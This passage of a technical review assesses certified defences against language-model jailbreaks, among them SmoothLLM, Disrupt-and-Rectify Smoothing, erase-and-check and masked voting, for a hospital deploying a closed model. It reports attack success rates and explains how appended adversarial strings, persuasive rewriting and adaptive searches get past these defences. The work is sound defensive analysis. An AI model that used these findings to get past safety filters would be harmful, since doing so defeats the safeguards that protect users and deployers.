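*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applies the majority vote to prompts and needs only query access to the model. It makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and sends the copies to the model. If the model complies with more than half of them, SmoothLLM returns one of the compliant replies. Otherwise it returns a refusal.

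The defense targets attacks in which a search program appends a string of seemingly random characters to a harmful request. Changing a few of these characters tends to make the attack fail. Without a defense, the strings succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2, two models with public parameters. When the defense used more than six copies of each request, with characters replaced at random, the success rate fell below 1% on both models.

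The hospital would pay for N queries per prompt, usually no more than 20. Random typos also make ordinary questions harder to understand. Changing 5% of the characters in each of 20 copies lowered Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 76.7% to 70.3%.

Robey and colleagues also derived a certificate. Unlike an image certificate, it has to assume that the attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that the string always fails once k or more of its characters have changed and works otherwise. The defender can then calculate how often random changes hit at least k of those characters, and use that to calculate how often the vote ends in a refusal.

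### The (k, ε) condition

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna. Attacks became less successful as more characters changed, but their success rate fell gradually and did not reach zero at any fixed k. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore allow some failures. An attack string is (k, ε)-unstable if

P(the model complies, given that at least k characters of the string have changed) ≤ ε

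Suppose the prompt has m characters, s of them in the attack string, and the wrapper changes M characters in each copy. Let X be the number of changes that fall within the string, and let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b things from a. The probability α that the model refuses a single copy satisfies

α ≥ (1 − ε) · P(X ≥ k), where P(X = i) = C(s, i) · C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M)

The wrapper refuses if at least half the copies receive a refusal, which has the probability

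P(refusal) = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and the wrapper changes 24 characters. On average, ten of the changes fall within the attack string, and the probability that at least six do is 97.8%. With k = 6 and ε = 0.05, α is at least 0.95 · 0.978, or 92.9%. They suggest ten copies to reach a refusal probability of 95%, but their formula gives more than 99.99% for ten copies and 99.5% for two.

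The organisation that deploys the model has to estimate k and ε. It decides what residual risk it accepts, here 5%, then runs known attacks against the model, measures how often they still succeed after a given number of changes, and fits a curve. For attack strings on Llama 2, the curve was 0.292 · e^(−0.376i) + 0.013, where i is the number of changes, and it falls below 5% at six changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra advise repeating the calibration for each model and type of attack. They tested only models with 7 billion parameters, and they assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence.

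The curve averages over many attack strings, but the formula requires the ε of the particular string in the prompt. If 5% of strings survived every change and the other 95% survived none, the average would still be 5%. No number of copies would stop the resistant strings, so the wrapper would refuse 95% of attacks rather than 99.99%.

If an attack violates the condition, the guarantee no longer applies, and the hospital gets no warning. This is likely to happen when a second language model rewrites the request in persuasive ordinary language, because a few typos do not destroy the meaning of such text. If the model still complied with 60% of the altered copies, a vote over ten copies would end in a refusal only 37% of the time, and a vote over 100 copies about 3% of the time, because a larger vote is more likely to match the more common outcome.

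A better search can also find attack strings that hold up better against the defense. Robey and colleagues attacked a simplified version of SmoothLLM, their own defense, and found the resulting strings no stronger than ordinary ones. With a stronger search, Chen and colleagues reduced SmoothLLM's refusal rate on 50 harmful requests to between 62% and 68%, depending on the model. They think the true worst-case rate is even lower, because the defense's randomness makes successful attacks harder to find but doesn't eliminate them.

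### Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds a repair step that serves the same purpose as the denoiser in denoised smoothing. The wrapper randomly changes characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then repairs it with one of seven operations, such as spell-checking, translation or paraphrasing. The model receives readable text, but the attacker's exact wording is seldom restored because the repair rewrites the whole prompt. If the vote does not end in a refusal, the wrapper uses one more query to send the model the original prompt and returns that reply.

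Their theorem applies to any wrapper that votes in this way. If the model refuses each altered copy with probability α, the wrapper refuses the prompt with a probability of at least 1 − η whenever

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/η) / (2N))

With ten copies and η = 0.05, the theorem requires α to be at least 88.7%. A direct calculation shows that about 70% is enough, although Lin and colleagues call the bound tight. The theorem is also of little use for the two-copy version, which they recommend when speed matters, because it would guarantee a refusal probability of only 63% even if the model refused every altered copy.

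A bigger limitation is that α describes the attacked prompt itself. The Gaussian smoothing theorem uses the votes on one image to limit how far the vote can shift on any nearby image. Lin and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a model that usually refuses altered copies of a prompt will probably refuse in a vote over several of them. It does not connect one prompt to another, so a new attack may have any α.

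Lin and colleagues also calculate how much of a prompt the wrapper must disrupt. They assume that α rises by at least a fixed amount for each additional percent of disrupted text, and they call this rate a Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change but does not guarantee that it rises, so their calculation depends on another assumption about the attack.

The measured results are better than the theoretical ones. Lin and colleagues tested three models with public parameters and one closed model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023. The table shows results without the defense and with it, using ten copies.

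| Model | Success of persuasive rewriting | Success of an attack that combines strategies | Accuracy in following ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98% → 20% | 80% → 38% | 38.1% → 36.7% |
| Llama 2 | 12% → 2% | 31% → 1% | 36.6% → 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32% → 10% | 60% → 38% | 61.6% → 58.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 56% → 12% | 64% → 31% | 63.2% → 61.2% |

The defense lowered accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.6 percentage points. SmoothLLM lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy to 44.0%, so the repair step matters a lot to ordinary users.

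These figures come from a version in which a small network chooses the repair operation for each prompt. Lin and colleagues trained that network to block attacks and preserve ordinary answers, so the hospital would need sample attacks and further queries to train its own. Choosing the operation at random takes no training, but on GPT-3.5-turbo the random version let persuasive rewriting succeed 22% of the time and lowered accuracy to 56.4%.

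Persuasive rewriting succeeded against GPT-3.5-turbo 16% of the time when the attacker could adapt to the defended system. The attack that combines strategies succeeded on almost a third of requests even without adapting, which is a high rate for a defense described as "guaranteed" in the paper's title.

Two copies were enough to keep the success rate of appended strings at or below 1%, and took 1.6 seconds per prompt, compared with 7.7 seconds for ten. The wrapper works with any closed model because it only sends prompts and reads replies. Paraphrasing and translating also normally require a language model, which the hospital would have to run itself or pay for.

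### Guarantees for every attack in a set

Some certificates for text cover attacks that nobody has tried. Kumar and colleagues' erase-and-check uses a filter, a separate program that classifies prompts as harmful or safe. To guard against up to 20 appended tokens, the system runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. The system blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these 21 versions.

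If an attacker appends 20 tokens or fewer to a request that the filter recognises as harmful, one of the 21 versions is the original request, so the filter will flag it no matter how the attacker chose the tokens. With Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues certified detection for 92% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard collection. The system let 97% of safe prompts through.

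If the attacker may insert a block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in the prompt, a prompt of 100 tokens takes about 1,800 checks. If the attacker may scatter up to six tokens, the same prompt takes about 1.3 billion. The hospital can run the filter on its own computers, so these checks don't use the company's model. The certificate covers only the filter's decision, and only when the attacker adds text rather than rewording the prompt. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the attack that combines strategies still succeeded 40% of the time against GPT-3.5-turbo with this defense. Accuracy on ordinary instructions fell from 63.2% to 47.2%.

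Chen and colleagues cover replaced tokens as well, with a version of randomized smoothing for text. In one variant, the wrapper hides each token with probability β and asks a detector whether the remaining text is harmful. Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens. With probability βᵈ, the wrapper happens to hide all of them, and the detector then sees the same text as it would have without the attack. If the detector flags a share p of the masked copies of the original request, it therefore flags at least

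p − (1 − βᵈ)

of the copies of any attacked version. Take β = 0.9 and a system that blocks a prompt when at least half the copies are flagged. Six replaced tokens can lower the share by at most 47 points, so the certificate holds for six if p is at least 96.9%. For seven replaced tokens, it fails even at p = 100%.

The bound requires no assumptions about the detector or the attack, and the same general method reproduces the Gaussian certificate for images. But at β = 0.9, the detector receives on average two tokens of a 20-token request and has to recognise the harm from those, which keeps the certified radii small. Chen and colleagues used a related method, which replaces tokens at random instead of hiding them, to certify a detector built on OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens on AdvBench.

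Such certificates also take more queries than SmoothLLM or Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing. At the 0.1% error probability usual for images, ten unanimous votes give a lower bound on p of only 50.1%, which certifies no replaced tokens. Certifying six tokens at β = 0.9 takes at least 217 unanimous votes.

### Training the model to read masked prompts

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report much larger radii. Their wrapper also hides part of the user's prompt in each copy and takes a vote. Ordinary language models do badly on such fragments, so Cheng and colleagues fine-tune the model to recognise harmful requests from partial text. Deleting words or inserting a mask symbol confuses the model, so they instead hide tokens inside the network by preventing later tokens from attending to them.

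Both steps require the model's parameters. They were run on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which anyone can download, but the hospital could not run them on a closed model. Only the owner can therefore fine-tune a closed model, as with image classifiers.

The fine-tuning seems to work against known attacks. With 70% of the tokens kept, the success rate of appended strings fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

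The theorem behind the certificates does not match its proof. Let ρ be the probability that a copy contains none of the changed tokens. The theorem requires the winning answer's lead to exceed 1 − 2ρ, but the proof derives a threshold of 2(1 − ρ). With 70% of the tokens kept and one token changed, ρ is 0.3, so the proof's threshold is 140%, which no lead can exceed.

Cheng and colleagues' worst-case example shows that the stricter condition is correct. In it, the model gives the attacker's answer whenever it sees a certain trigger word. A single trigger word appears in 70% of the copies, so the attacker's answer wins the vote even if the model refused every copy of the original request. The reported average radius of 14.6 tokens is therefore unproven. Even under the looser condition, 100,000 unanimous votes would certify at most seven tokens at this setting.

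Under the correct condition, keeping 10% of the tokens certifies up to six changes, which matches the masking example above. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 68.3% with 90% of the tokens kept and 34.2% with 10% kept. Guessing would give 25%.

### Conversations

The hospital's assistant also has to stay safe over a whole conversation, because a user can approach a harmful request gradually. If each reply is certified safe with a probability of 95%, the guarantee for ten replies is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) improves on this by assuming that a conversation that is safe by a wide margin tends to remain so. If the probability of this is 98% at each turn, the guarantee for ten turns rises to 82%.

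That probability has to hold at every safe point in a conversation and against every permitted attacker, but Liu and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They tested the method on six models, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's closed model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models stayed safe more often than the bounds required, even when attackers steered the conversation through the meaning of their messages. The guarantee covers only small edits to each message, up to five characters in most tests, so it does not extend to such attacks.

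### Comparison with image certificates

| Method | Attacks covered | What the guarantee depends on | Access to the company's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian smoothing of images | Every change within the ℓ2 radius | Votes on the image | Queries |
| Erase-and-check (Kumar and colleagues) | Every addition up to a set length | The filter recognising the original request | None |
| Smoothed detector (Chen and colleagues) | Every replacement of up to d tokens | Votes on the original request | Queries, if the model serves as the detector |
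| SmoothLLM with the (k, ε) condition | Attack strings that meet the condition | k and ε measured on known attacks | Queries |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing | Prompts whose altered copies the model usually refuses | A refusal rate measured on known attacks | Queries |
| Conversation bounds (Liu and colleagues) | Small edits to each message | Probabilities estimated by sampling | Queries |
| Masking with fine-tuning (Cheng and colleagues) | Token changes, but far fewer than reported | Votes on the original request | Parameters |

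Only erase-and-check and the smoothed detector give the hospital, which cannot access the parameters, the kind of guarantee that smoothing gives for images. Both certify that a detector recognises a harmful request, so neither guarantees how the company's model replies to a prompt that gets past the detector. The hospital can calculate the guarantee only for harmful requests it has thought of, because the proof starts from the request's original wording.

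Erase-and-check also stays valid when the company updates its language model, because the filter belongs to the hospital.
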